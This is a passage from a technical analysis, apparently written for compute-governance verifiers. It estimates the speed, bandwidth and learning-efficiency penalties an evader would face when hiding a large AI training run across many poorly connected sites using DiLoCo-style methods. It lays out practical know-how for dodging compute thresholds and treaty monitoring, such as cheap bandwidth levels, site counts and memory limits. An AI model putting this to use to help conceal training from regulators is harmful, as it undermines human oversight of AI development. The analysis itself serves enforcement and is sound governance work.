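The table assumes an honest batch of 25 million tokens, the baseline Khona and colleagues used. The 17 million column uses Merrill's plateau without adjustment. This is deliberately pessimistic for the evader, because the plateau is the batch size at which loss begins to rise, not the one at which the text needed doubles.

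| Sites | Batch (tokens) | Penalty if B_crit is 17 million | Penalty if B_crit is 76 million | Penalty if B_crit is 114 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 75 million | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 600 | 300 million | 7.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 1 billion | 24 | 11 | 8 |

In the middle case, going from 600 sites to 2,000 cuts the number of steps by 14 percent but nearly triples the compute. The number of sites at which these penalties apply is just as sensitive to each site's minimum batch. If each site needed 2 million tokens per update, the same penalties would apply with a quarter as many sites. Slow links raise that minimum, because chips must process more text between exchanges to stay busy.

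An evader with years to spare can keep the batch small by using fewer sites for longer. Overtraining also helps, because the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text. At fixed compute, a model with seven times the ideal number of tokens per parameter trains on 2.6 times as much text, which raises the critical batch size by a factor of about 1.6. Bergsma and colleagues found that when both used large batches, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20, in both compute and time. The small models that an evader must use when its sites lack memory are therefore somewhat easier to spread over many sites.

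### Why mixture-of-experts models change the count

Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts. Most of their parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. If it uses k of N experts per token and spreads the tokens evenly, each expert receives k ÷ N of the batch. With 8 of 256 experts and a batch of 100 million tokens, each expert receives about 3 million tokens, while the layers that all tokens share receive the full 100 million. Khona and colleagues conclude that the problems from larger batches arise in the shared layers. Since experts often hold more than 90 percent of the parameters, a mixture of experts may tolerate a larger batch than a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

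Mixture-of-experts models also train on more text for a given amount of compute, because each token passes through only part of the model. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 4.5 times what a dense model at the Chinchilla ratio would use for the same compute. By Bergsma's law, the extra text alone would double the critical batch size, although nobody has fitted the law to these models.

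The smallest efficient batch per site also rises, because an expert that receives too few tokens leaves its chips underused. If this sets the site's minimum, a model that routes each token to 8 of 256 experts may need up to 32 times as much text per update at each site as a dense model would. The number of useful sites could then fall even though the critical batch size has risen. Whether a mixture of experts is easier to split therefore depends on both batch sizes, which an analyst would need to estimate for the particular model.

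### Do low-communication methods tolerate larger batches?

Charles and colleagues report that DiLoCo tolerates a significantly larger batch than ordinary training, and their data support this for the total batch across all replicas. In their fits for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the best total batch for eight DiLoCo replicas is about 3.5 times the best batch for ordinary training. The results of ordinary training also worsened faster as the batch grew, and at large enough batches even DiLoCo with eight replicas did better.

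Part of DiLoCo's tolerance for larger batches comes from the extra momentum step it applies at each synchronization, not from splitting the run. Doubling or quadrupling the batch hurt ordinary training badly but had little effect on DiLoCo with a single replica.

Adding replicas helps less than claimed. Across all the runs, the best total batch size grew only in proportion to the number of replicas raised to the power 0.34. Going from one replica to eight therefore doubles the best total batch, and each replica's share falls to a quarter of what the single replica handled. With 64 replicas, the share would fall to about 6 percent if the fit held that far. An evader could add sites without shrinking their shares only if the best total batch grew in direct proportion to the number of replicas.

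Charles and colleagues measured small loss gaps, such as 1.1 percent at eight replicas, using the best total batch size for each number of replicas. Those gaps therefore apply only if every replica can work efficiently with a share of the batch that shrinks as replicas are added. If a site's chips need more text per update than that share provides, the evader must either leave them partly idle or train with a batch larger than the best size, and the measured gap understates its loss.

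## Speed lost when data centers are joined by slow links

An exchange of updates that takes seconds or less inside one cluster can take days over an ordinary internet connection, and the chips may sit idle until the exchange finishes.

### The utilization formula

An analyst can estimate the wait from the size of the exchange and the speed of the link:

synchronization time = data exchanged ÷ bandwidth + latency

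Latency is the time a signal takes to reach the other end. It is usually a fraction of a second, so most estimates leave it out. Each site sends its own update and receives the combined one, so the data exchanged is about twice the number of parameters times the number of bits per parameter. A link that runs at full speed in both directions at once halves the time. If the chips stop computing during the exchange,

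utilization = computing time ÷ (computing time + waiting time)

Utilization here reflects only the time lost to the link, not the other losses that keep even an undisguised run below peak speed. The speed penalty is 1 ÷ utilization if the undisguised run spends almost no time waiting for data.

Epoch AI applies this arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on home connections that upload at 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Ordinary training synchronizes after every update. At 32 bits per parameter, each exchange moves 43 trillion bits (2 × 671 billion × 32) and takes about 8 days. With 63 million tokens per update, the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens require 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone take about 5,000 years. If the computing took 100 days, utilization would be about 0.005 percent.

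Almost all of that delay comes from synchronizing after every update. Synchronizing once every 500 steps, the longest interval Epoch AI cites from the original DiLoCo experiments, would cut 5,000 years to about ten. Also sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 would cut it further, to a little over one year. Ordinary training therefore cannot run over home connections, but an evader could use these methods, so 5,000 years is not an estimate of the delay they would face.

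Actual training runs over the internet have lost much less speed. Prime Intellect, a start-up, used DiLoCo to train the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on scattered computers. According to Epoch AI, the computers worked for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronized for 7. Utilization was 38 ÷ 45, or 84 percent, for a speed penalty of 1.18. Covenant-72B, a later model with 72.7 billion parameters, spent 94.5 percent of its time computing, according to Rahman, for a penalty of 1.06.

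### What makes the wait longer

The data in an exchange and the arithmetic per token both grow with the number of parameters. In a dense model, the size therefore cancels out:

synchronization time ÷ computing time = (bits per parameter × site speed) ÷ (3 × tokens between exchanges × bandwidth)

Site speed is the number of operations per second that the site's chips deliver, and the tokens are those the site processes between exchanges. Faster chips make the ratio worse because they finish sooner and then wait just as long. A site can compensate for a slow link by processing more text between exchanges, but this requires either larger batches, which waste text above the critical size, or less frequent synchronization, which lowers the quality of the model.

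A mixture-of-experts model is harder to synchronize than a dense one because the sites exchange all its parameters but compute with only a fraction of them for each token. If a model uses one-eighteenth of its parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 roughly does, the sites exchange 18 times as much data in each synchronization as they would for a dense model that takes the same compute per token.

The ratio of synchronization time to computing time also rises with the scale of the run. In Epoch AI's analysis, a model *n* times larger that trains in the same time at the Chinchilla ratio needs *n*² times as much computing power, but its batch grows only as *n* to the power 0.3. Synchronization time therefore grows relative to computing time as *n* to the power 1.7. A run with ten times the compute would have a ratio about seven times as high on the same links. An evader can avoid much of this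 increase by taking longer, since fewer chips then share the same batch.

### Computing while the data travels

Chips can also continue training while an update is on its way. If the two activities do not interfere, the chips wait only for the part of the exchange that outlasts the computing:

waiting time = synchronization time − computing time, or zero if the exchange finishes first

Utilization is then the computing time divided by the longer of the computing time and the exchange time. In INTELLECT-1, the 7-minute exchange would have fit within the 38 minutes of computing, and the links could have been five times slower without making any chip wait.

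Ordinary training can overlap less of its communication with computation, because the gradients appear only during the backward pass, which takes about two-thirds of each step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 5-billion-parameter model at two data centers, with one second of computing per step. It compared ordinary training with Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's newest version of DiLoCo, in which replicas do not wait for one another. The table gives the bandwidth each needs, in gigabits per second (Gbps).

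| Method | 50% utilization | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49 | 81 | 104 | 195 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 0.58 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per value | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

With Decoupled DiLoCo, raising utilization from 50 to 99 percent takes about four times the bandwidth. An analyst who overestimates the bandwidth of the evader's links by a factor of four could therefore miss a twofold speed penalty. If the links have far more bandwidth than 99 percent utilization requires, the same error makes no difference.

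*Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) found that overlapping communication with computing slowed the computing by 18.9 percent on average and by up to 40 percent, because both compete for the chip's resources. Doing one after the other was still 10.2 percent slower overall than overlapping them. These measurements come from single servers, where chips exchange data often and very fast. The slowdown should be smaller when a site only sends an occasional update over a slow link, and it also affects the honest baseline.

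### The cost of each drop in bandwidth

An evader with a slow link would redesign the run around it instead of waiting longer. Rahman's simulator therefore searches, at each bandwidth, for the cheapest hardware that reaches 10^25 FLOP after accounting for the losses from spreading the run out. The resulting models differ in quality, so the last column divides the hardware cost by effective compute.

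| Bandwidth | Hardware cost | Cost relative to 1 Gbps | Relative cost per unit of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | $12.9 million | 1 | 1 |
| 300 Mbps | $18.6 million | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 Mbps | $30.7 million | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 30 Mbps | $118.6 million | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| 10 Mbps | $2.79 billion | 216 | 130 |

Reducing bandwidth from 1 Gbps to 100 Mbps multiplies the cost of training by 2.4, and reducing it further to 10 Mbps multiplies the cost by another 91. Ordinary connections are fast enough to avoid the steeper increase. The cost is $30.7 million at average American internet speeds and $34.3 million at average Chinese speeds. Rahman estimates that training at 100 Mbps costs about three times as much as training in one place, which would not deter a well-funded evader.

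Between 1 Gbps and 30 Mbps, the simulated evader mostly avoids idle chips by synchronizing less often, but the model then learns less per operation. At 30 Mbps, the run performs about five times as many operations as at 1 Gbps for a similar result. At 10 Mbps, the chips are mostly idle. That run performs slightly fewer operations than the one at 100 Mbps but uses 91 times as much hardware, so if both last the full 740 days, each of its chips does about 1 percent as much training as a chip in the 100 Mbps run.

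The bandwidth at which the bend occurs is uncertain. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many replicas. Better compression would also move the bend toward slower links. The Covenant-72B training run compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, roughly nine times more than the simulator first assumed. To slow training by capping bandwidth, a verifier would need to set the cap well below what households have now.

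### When distance matters

Rahman finds that latency has no significant effect on low-communication training. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through ordinary fiber. Even a delay of 100 milliseconds, typical of a poor internet connection, would have lengthened INTELLECT-1's 7-minute exchanges by only 0.02 percent.

Latency matters much more when chips exchange many small messages in quick succession. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated ordinary training of a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 chips in two data centers, which synchronized layer by layer at every step. With H100s, training was about 26 times slower when the data centers were 1,000 kilometers apart than when they were 0.3 kilometers apart. With older A100s, which take longer to compute each step, it was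 about 4 times slower. Below 10 kilometers, training lost almost no speed. In a smaller simulation, doubling the bandwidth improved utilization by less than 1 percent.

The researchers, who work for the optical fiber maker Corning, left the bundling of gradient messages to later work. A developer who sends the whole gradient at once incurs the delay from distance far fewer times per step. The 26-fold slowdown is therefore close to a worst case for ordinary training, and it hardly applies to replicas that exchange updates every few minutes.

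### When one site cannot hold the model

The calculations so far assume that every site can hold a whole replica. A site has to store the weights, the gradients and the running averages that the optimizer keeps. With common settings these take about 16 bytes per parameter. It also needs room for activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. The condition is

memory at the site ≥ 16 bytes × parameters + room for activations

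The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. Together these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 80 billion parameters. At the Chinchilla ratio, training a model of that size takes about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft's limit of 10^24. To use much more compute, an evader must overtrain a model that fits or split each replica between sites. However, the draft limits speed, and chips of equal speed can have different amounts of memory, so Rahman recommends limiting memory at unregistered sites as well.

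When each site holds a whole replica, the sites exchange weights only once per synchronization, however much text they have processed in between. If a replica is split so that half its layers are at another site, the activations for every token must cross the slow link, and the corresponding gradients must travel back. The second site has nothing to work on until the activations arrive.

Suppose a 150-billion-parameter model is split between two sites with 16 H100s each. At 40 percent of peak speed, the 32 chips could process about 14,000 tokens per second. If each token's activations consist of 12,000 16-bit numbers, a 100 Mbps link between the sites can carry activations for only about 520 tokens per second. Training would then run about 27 times slower.

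Slow links hold back larger models somewhat less, because doubling a model's width doubles its activations but quadruples its computation. Compressing the activations also helps, and Epoch AI describes a method that shrank them by up to 100 times in an 8-billion-parameter model. But compression introduces some error at every boundary between sites. Under Rahman's conservative assumptions, a replica split into eight parts keeps only about 56 percent of its effective compute.

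### Open training across company sites

The same formula applies to large companies that train openly across several sites, but their links are far better. Sevilla and Troynikov (2025), in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, worked out what a 10-gigawatt run would need if it used 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The model being trained would have 72 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

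Each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens and takes about 4.8 seconds to process. The links carry 6 petabits per second, 100 million times the speed of the home connection in Epoch AI's example. Sending the gradients takes about 190 milliseconds and latency adds 24, so utilization is about 96 percent even if communication doesn't overlap with computation. A 100-day run would take at most 5 days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

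This result depends on the very large batch, which Sevilla and Troynikov extrapolated from the law by Bergsma and colleagues. If the critical batch size leveled off at 17 million tokens, as in the experiments by Merrill and colleagues, each batch would have to finish in about 73 milliseconds to keep the run at 100 days. Utilization without overlap would fall to about 25 percent. Faster links could raise it to at most 75 percent, because they would not remove the latency.

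The largest companies now join their data centers with dedicated high-bandwidth links, which *GeoPipe* (2025), a system for training across data centers, treats as impractical. It assumes that developers must use shared links, which slow training substantially. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an AI-only network joining its Fairwater data centers, and TechInformed reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber for it in a year. Google Cloud says it can connect 134,000 of its TPU chips in one data center, and more than a million across several sites, into a single training cluster. These announcements show that the companies expect multi-site training to be worthwhile, but they describe capacity and don't report how much speed is lost.

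In one direct comparison published by Google, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas spread across the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as an identical run in a single data center. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, gives the bandwidth as 2 to 5 Gbps and says the run was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The paper calls the comparison with conventional synchronization somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run. The near-equal speed is the more useful result, though the model was small by frontier standards.

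Long-distance links might also carry more training traffic than their usual specifications suggest. Operators design them to deliver data without errors 99.999 percent of the time, but in simulations for *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) found that training over such links needed only 5 bits per value and that a site could miss 2 percent of exchanges. Over 1,000 kilometers, sending 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of values a link could carry, while loosening the reliability requirement increased it by only 6 percent.

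Those requirements come from a model with 22,000 parameters. Reddy also trained a 70-million-parameter language model in one short run, and a single bit per value was enough. At Google, Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that in a 2-billion-parameter model, 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, but 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and 1 bit by 83 percent. This suggests that one bit would not be enough for larger models. For this simple kind of compression, an analyst should assume about 4 bits per value.

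An evader cannot easily copy the companies' networks. Sevilla and Troynikov expect permits for fiber across several states to be complicated even for a company that builds openly. They also see little benefit in using very small data centers, except perhaps for concealment. The efficiency of openly conducted multi-site training is therefore weak evidence about the speed of a hidden run on ordinary connections, but it does show that a run split across a few large, well-connected sites would lose almost no speed.

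### Time regained from hardware failures

Splitting a run can also save time, because chips break down. In ordinary training, one failure stops every chip. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 100,000-GPU Meta cluster, spread over several nearby buildings, has a failure about every 18 minutes. A full restart takes 10 minutes, which leaves 44 percent of the time for training. When Meta restarted only the failed replica and let the others continue training, the interruption fell to 3 minutes and the time left for training rose to 80 percent. Meta keeps each replica inside one building, so only the exchange between replicas crosses the slower links.

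Meta's replicas still exchange gradients at every step, so a slow one can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this by letting each replica train at its own pace. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. Ordinary training here means training that can drop failed chips and continue after a short pause.

| Chips | Useful time, ordinary training | Useful time, Decoupled DiLoCo with 8 replicas |
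|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% |

At 1.2 million chips, the split run gets 1.5 times as much useful time from the same hardware. Google's announcement shows a larger gap, 27 percent against 88 percent, because it compares Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary training that cannot drop failed chips. The simulated failure rate is also high compared with Meta's figures, which imply that each chip fails about once every 3.4 years. At that rate, a cluster would need about 4 million chips to have chip failures as often as the simulated cluster of 1.2 million.

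A hidden run would gain very little from this. The 3,200 H100s that could reach California's threshold in a year would have a failure only about once every three hours, even at Google's simulated rate, and would lose well under 1 percent of their time to pauses of tens of seconds. An honest developer can also save the same time without slow links by dividing a single large cluster into independent replicas. At scales where the savings are large, an analyst should therefore include them in the honest baseline and not subtract them from the penalty for disguise.

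## Learning lost when sites synchronize less often

Sites that exchange updates less often spend less time waiting, but each operation improves the model less. Researchers have tested DiLoCo with a few replicas of fairly large models or with many replicas of small ones. A disguised run may need hundreds of replicas of a large model.

### How DiLoCo works

All replicas begin a round of training with the same weights. The round has four steps:

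1. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own data, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW.
2. It subtracts its starting weights from its new weights, which gives its change for the round.
3. The replicas exchange their changes and average them.
4. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, applies the average change to the starting weights. Every replica begins the next round from the result.

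With M replicas, the last two steps are

average change = (change 1 + change 2 + … + change M) ÷ M

new weights = starting weights + outer learning rate × (average change + momentum)

The momentum term carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, so the model moves further in directions that successive rounds share. Without momentum, and with an outer learning rate of 1, the new weights would be the average of the replicas' weights. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas and got a final loss of 2.950 with momentum and 2.990 without it.

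Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, divides the weights into fragments and synchronizes each on its own schedule, which spreads the traffic over time. Replicas continue training while a fragment synchronizes and apply the result a few steps late. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, short delays like these barely affect model quality.

### Why replicas drift apart

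Each replica trains on different text, so noise pushes its weights in a slightly different direction at every step. Ordinary training averages out much of that noise before the next step. In DiLoCo, each replica takes many steps between averages, so it computes its gradients at weights that drift further from the other replicas' weights. Some of what it learns is useful only at its own weights and is lost in the averaging.

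Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, give a formula for how far apart the replicas can get:

average squared distance between two replicas ≤ 2 × η² × σ² × H

Here η is the replicas' learning rate between synchronizations, and σ² is an upper limit on the noise in their gradients. Quadrupling H doubles the limit on the typical distance. Adding replicas also raises the limit if the total batch stays the same, because each replica then computes its gradients from less text and σ² grows in proportion to the number of replicas. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and the measured distances did not track how well the models trained. The formula therefore explains why the loss grows with H and with the number of replicas, but cannot predict by how much.

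Averaging the replicas' changes also makes the combined change smaller. In Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the changes from different replicas were nearly at right angles to one another. The average of 16 equally long changes at right angles is a quarter as long as each of them. Google's researchers corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. In a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas, this raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tasks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tasks. With eight replicas, no method was consistently best.

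### The gap with up to eight replicas

Charles and colleagues measured the loss gap most carefully. For each model size up to 2.4 billion parameters, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size and trained at the Chinchilla ratio. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table shows how much higher the final loss was than in ordinary training.

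| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

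A run split between two sites therefore learns at least as well as ordinary training once the model has a few billion parameters. With more replicas, the gap with ordinary training shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models get larger.

The results for the two largest models only partly support that conclusion. The curves fitted to the smaller models imply that four replicas should overtake ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters and reach a loss about 0.35 percent lower at 10 billion. Instead, the loss with four replicas was 0.006 higher than in ordinary training at 2.4 billion, 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The predicted settings may partly explain this, since the advantage of single-replica DiLoCo also halved between 2.4 and 4 billion parameters. Still, an analyst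 should not assume that the gap will keep shrinking to zero.

### Converting a loss gap into compute

In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, the loss of ordinary training fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.048. Turning this around gives a formula for converting any gap:

compute factor = (1 + loss gap)^(1 ÷ 0.048) ≈ (1 + loss gap)^21

The 3.9 percent gap at 35 million parameters is equivalent to needing 2.2 times the compute, while four replicas at 10 billion parameters need only about 6 percent more compute than ordinary training. Both figures are slightly too low if the undisguised baseline uses single-replica DiLoCo.

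This formula treats loss as if it could fall all the way to zero, whereas the Chinchilla law has a floor, E. As a model approaches the floor, each further reduction in loss takes more compute, so the same gap represents a larger penalty. With the floor of about 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the conversion becomes

compute factor = (1 + gap ÷ (loss − E))^(1 ÷ 0.178)

where the gap is now in units of loss, not a percentage, and "loss" is what an ordinary run with the same compute would reach.

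At 2.4 billion parameters, the two formulas nearly agree. Closing a 1.1 percent gap takes 1.25 times the compute by the first and 1.3 times by the second. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the first still gives 1.25, but the second gives about 3. Even the gap of 0.006 with four replicas would require about 40 percent more compute at that scale if it shrank no further. These figures are rough because the floor varies with the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens. Still, an analyst should convert the gap into compute at the scale of the suspected run, because a factor from a small experiment can understate the penalty considerably.

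### Extrapolating to thousands of replicas

Epoch AI derives its sixfold estimate for 10,000 replicas from its 1.5-fold estimate for eight. Eight replicas are three doublings from one, and 10,000 are about 13.3. If every doubling costs the same, the factor for 10,000 replicas is

1.5^(13.3 ÷ 3) ≈ 6

Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and the result is sensitive to model size. Under the first conversion formula, the penalty for going from one replica to eight is a factor of about 2.3 at 35 million parameters, 1.5 at 550 million and 1.35 at 2.4 billion. Extending these to 10,000 replicas in the same way gives factors of 37, 6 and 3.8. The sixfold estimate therefore fits a model of about 550 million parameters, far smaller than any a verifier would worry about. If only model size mattered, the estimate would probably be too high for a large run.

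The assumption that every doubling carries the same penalty errs in the other direction. Horoi and colleagues tested it by training their 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 replicas, synchronizing every 30 steps. They also tested IsoLoCo, their modification of DiLoCo, which evens out the average change so that a few directions do not dominate it. The table converts their losses into compute factors, using the exponent from Charles and colleagues and comparing each method with its own single-replica version.

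| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 26 | 9.1 |

Each doubling of the number of replicas adds a larger penalty than the last. With 128 replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 16.5 percent higher than in ordinary training, and the penalty was ten times what Epoch AI's rule predicts. The lowest replica efficiency in Rahman's simulated runs, 0.15, corresponds to a factor of about 7, but those runs assume far more than 128 replicas.

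These results overstate the problem for an evader with large sites. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch at about 524,000 tokens, so with 128 replicas, each had only 4,096 tokens per step, or two passages of text. Gradients from so little text are very noisy. A site that processes 500,000 tokens per step would drift much less, but 128 such sites would have a combined batch of 64 million tokens, which might itself make training less efficient.

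Larger models should also do better, but perhaps not by enough. When model size rose from 178 million to 512 million parameters, the gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training fell by a third with eight replicas, from 2.4 to 1.6 percent. With 64 replicas it fell by only a fifth, from 10.9 to 8.7 percent, even though the larger model used a batch about four times as large. If that pattern holds, increasing model size helps a run with many replicas less than results from a few replicas suggest.

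IsoLoCo's improvement may not carry over to other settings. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested the averaging method behind IsoLoCo and found that simpler averaging worked better. Its replicas synchronized one fragment of the model at every step, and its training experiments used at most 16 replicas, a scale at which IsoLoCo has less to correct. A verifier should assume that an evader will use whichever method works best for its run.

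The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. Charles and colleagues compared four equations for predicting loss from model size and number of replicas. The most accurate one puts the number of replicas in an exponent, so the loss rises ever faster as replicas are added. Epoch AI's rule corresponds to a simple power law, which predicted the largest models' losses less well. Charles and colleagues tested at most eight replicas, so they leave open which form holds for thousands. Six is therefore a reasonable middle guess for 10,000 replicas, but the true factor could be several times higher or somewhat lower.

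### The cost of longer intervals

Synchronizing less often appears to harm learning less than adding replicas does. Horoi and colleagues kept the number of replicas at eight and raised H, the number of steps between synchronizations, from 30 to 240. The loss rose from 2.950 to 3.008, which is equivalent to needing about 1.5 times the compute to reach the same loss. Raising the number of replicas from 8 to 64 at H = 30 increased the loss to 3.195, equivalent to needing about 5 times the compute. An evader with a slow link would therefore lose less learning by exchanging updates an eighth as often than by spreading the run over eight times as many sites.

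Rahman's formula seems to understate the penalty for infrequent synchronization in small models. With α at 0.05, the formula gives a penalty of about 5 percent for going from 30 steps between synchronizations to 240, while these losses imply 50 percent. It may be more accurate for large models. Charles and colleagues varied H from 1 to 300 and found that, above H = 1, the loss rose with H, but more slowly in larger models. Synchronizing at every step (H = 1) gave the worst results, so an evader loses nothing by leaving at least a few steps between synchronizations.

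The best interval also changes during a run. Late in training the learning rate is low, so replicas move less at each step and can go longer without an exchange. AutoLoCo measures how far the replicas have moved and how much of that movement remains after averaging, then adjusts the next interval and the outer optimizer accordingly. In *AutoLoCo*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the method with DiLoCo on a 215-million-parameter model with eight replicas and 50,000 training steps.

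| Method | Synchronizations | Final loss | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50,000 | 2.72 | 1 |
| DiLoCo | 100 | 2.80 | 1.8 |
| AutoLoCo | 73 | 2.78 | 1.6 |

AutoLoCo communicated 27 percent less than DiLoCo and recovered about a fifth of the lost quality. The rest of the gap remained even though the model trained on about 12 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, so long training does not by itself remove the penalty when a small model synchronizes only about every 500 steps. In a smaller test with four replicas, changing the synchronization intervals without adjusting the outer optimizer made the loss slightly worse than DiLoCo's.

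### Why benchmark scores can hide the gap

Google's results for Decoupled DiLoCo look better than those from the small-model experiments. With eight replicas, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports about the same benchmark scores as ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tasks, against 70.1 for ordinary training. Results were similar for mixture-of-experts models. The replicas synchronized each fragment every 24 steps, so these runs provide little evidence about much longer intervals.

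More training text seemed to close the gap with ordinary training. After 26 billion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 54.4 on text tasks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 55.1 with ordinary training. After 1.3 trillion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly higher, at 64.9 against 64.5. With 26 billion tokens, going from 8 to 16 replicas left the text score unchanged but lowered the average on image tasks from 37.6 to 33.6.

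Benchmarks are too noisy to reveal a modest compute penalty. In ordinary training of the 2-billion-parameter model, ten times as much text raised the average text score by 6.7 points, so 25 percent more text would be worth about 0.65 points. The same model scored 55.1, 55.9 and 54.4 with two, four and eight replicas. These differences are larger than 0.65 points and follow no consistent order. Two runs could therefore score the same even if one had a compute penalty of 25 percent or more. Loss on the same text is a better measure wherever it is available.

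### How far public runs have gone

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a much larger model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In March 2026 they called this the largest collaborative run of its kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed in total, with at most 20 in any round and 17 on average. Each held a full replica of the model and trained for 30 steps between exchanges.

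Lidin and colleagues compared the model with several others on seven benchmarks, whose average scores appear below. The compute figures come from the standard formula.

| Model | Where trained | Compute (FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 71.3 |
| K2 65B | One cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 69.3 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 69.6 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 49.0 |
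| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^22 | 61.3 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 57.7 |

Covenant-72B matched K2 with slightly less compute, which makes a very large penalty at this scale unlikely. But the models used different data and training recipes, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, and better data could hide a penalty of twofold or more. Consilience, which used a different low-communication method, scored poorly, which shows how much results can vary between internet runs. Nobody can calculate Covenant-72B's penalty factor without training the same model again on the same text in one cluster.

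The developers also had to adjust the run during training. Fewer participants joined than planned, so they held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to reach their target amount of text. When the loss later stopped improving, they lowered the outer learning rate. A company or state running its own sites would have more control over who takes part, but it could face similar problems the first time it trained at a new scale. The penalty factors above exclude the compute used in failed attempts.

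Covenant-72B used about half the compute that the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would allow, a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, such as Grok 4. The gap is smaller for most of the Claude models released in 2026, which used at most about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B.

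Epoch AI attributes the small size of public internet training runs mainly to limited money and chips, and expects internet training at frontier scale to be technically feasible. The compute used in internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough hardware this decade. A state or large company might already own the hardware, so the small size of public runs is weak evidence that a larger hidden run would fail.

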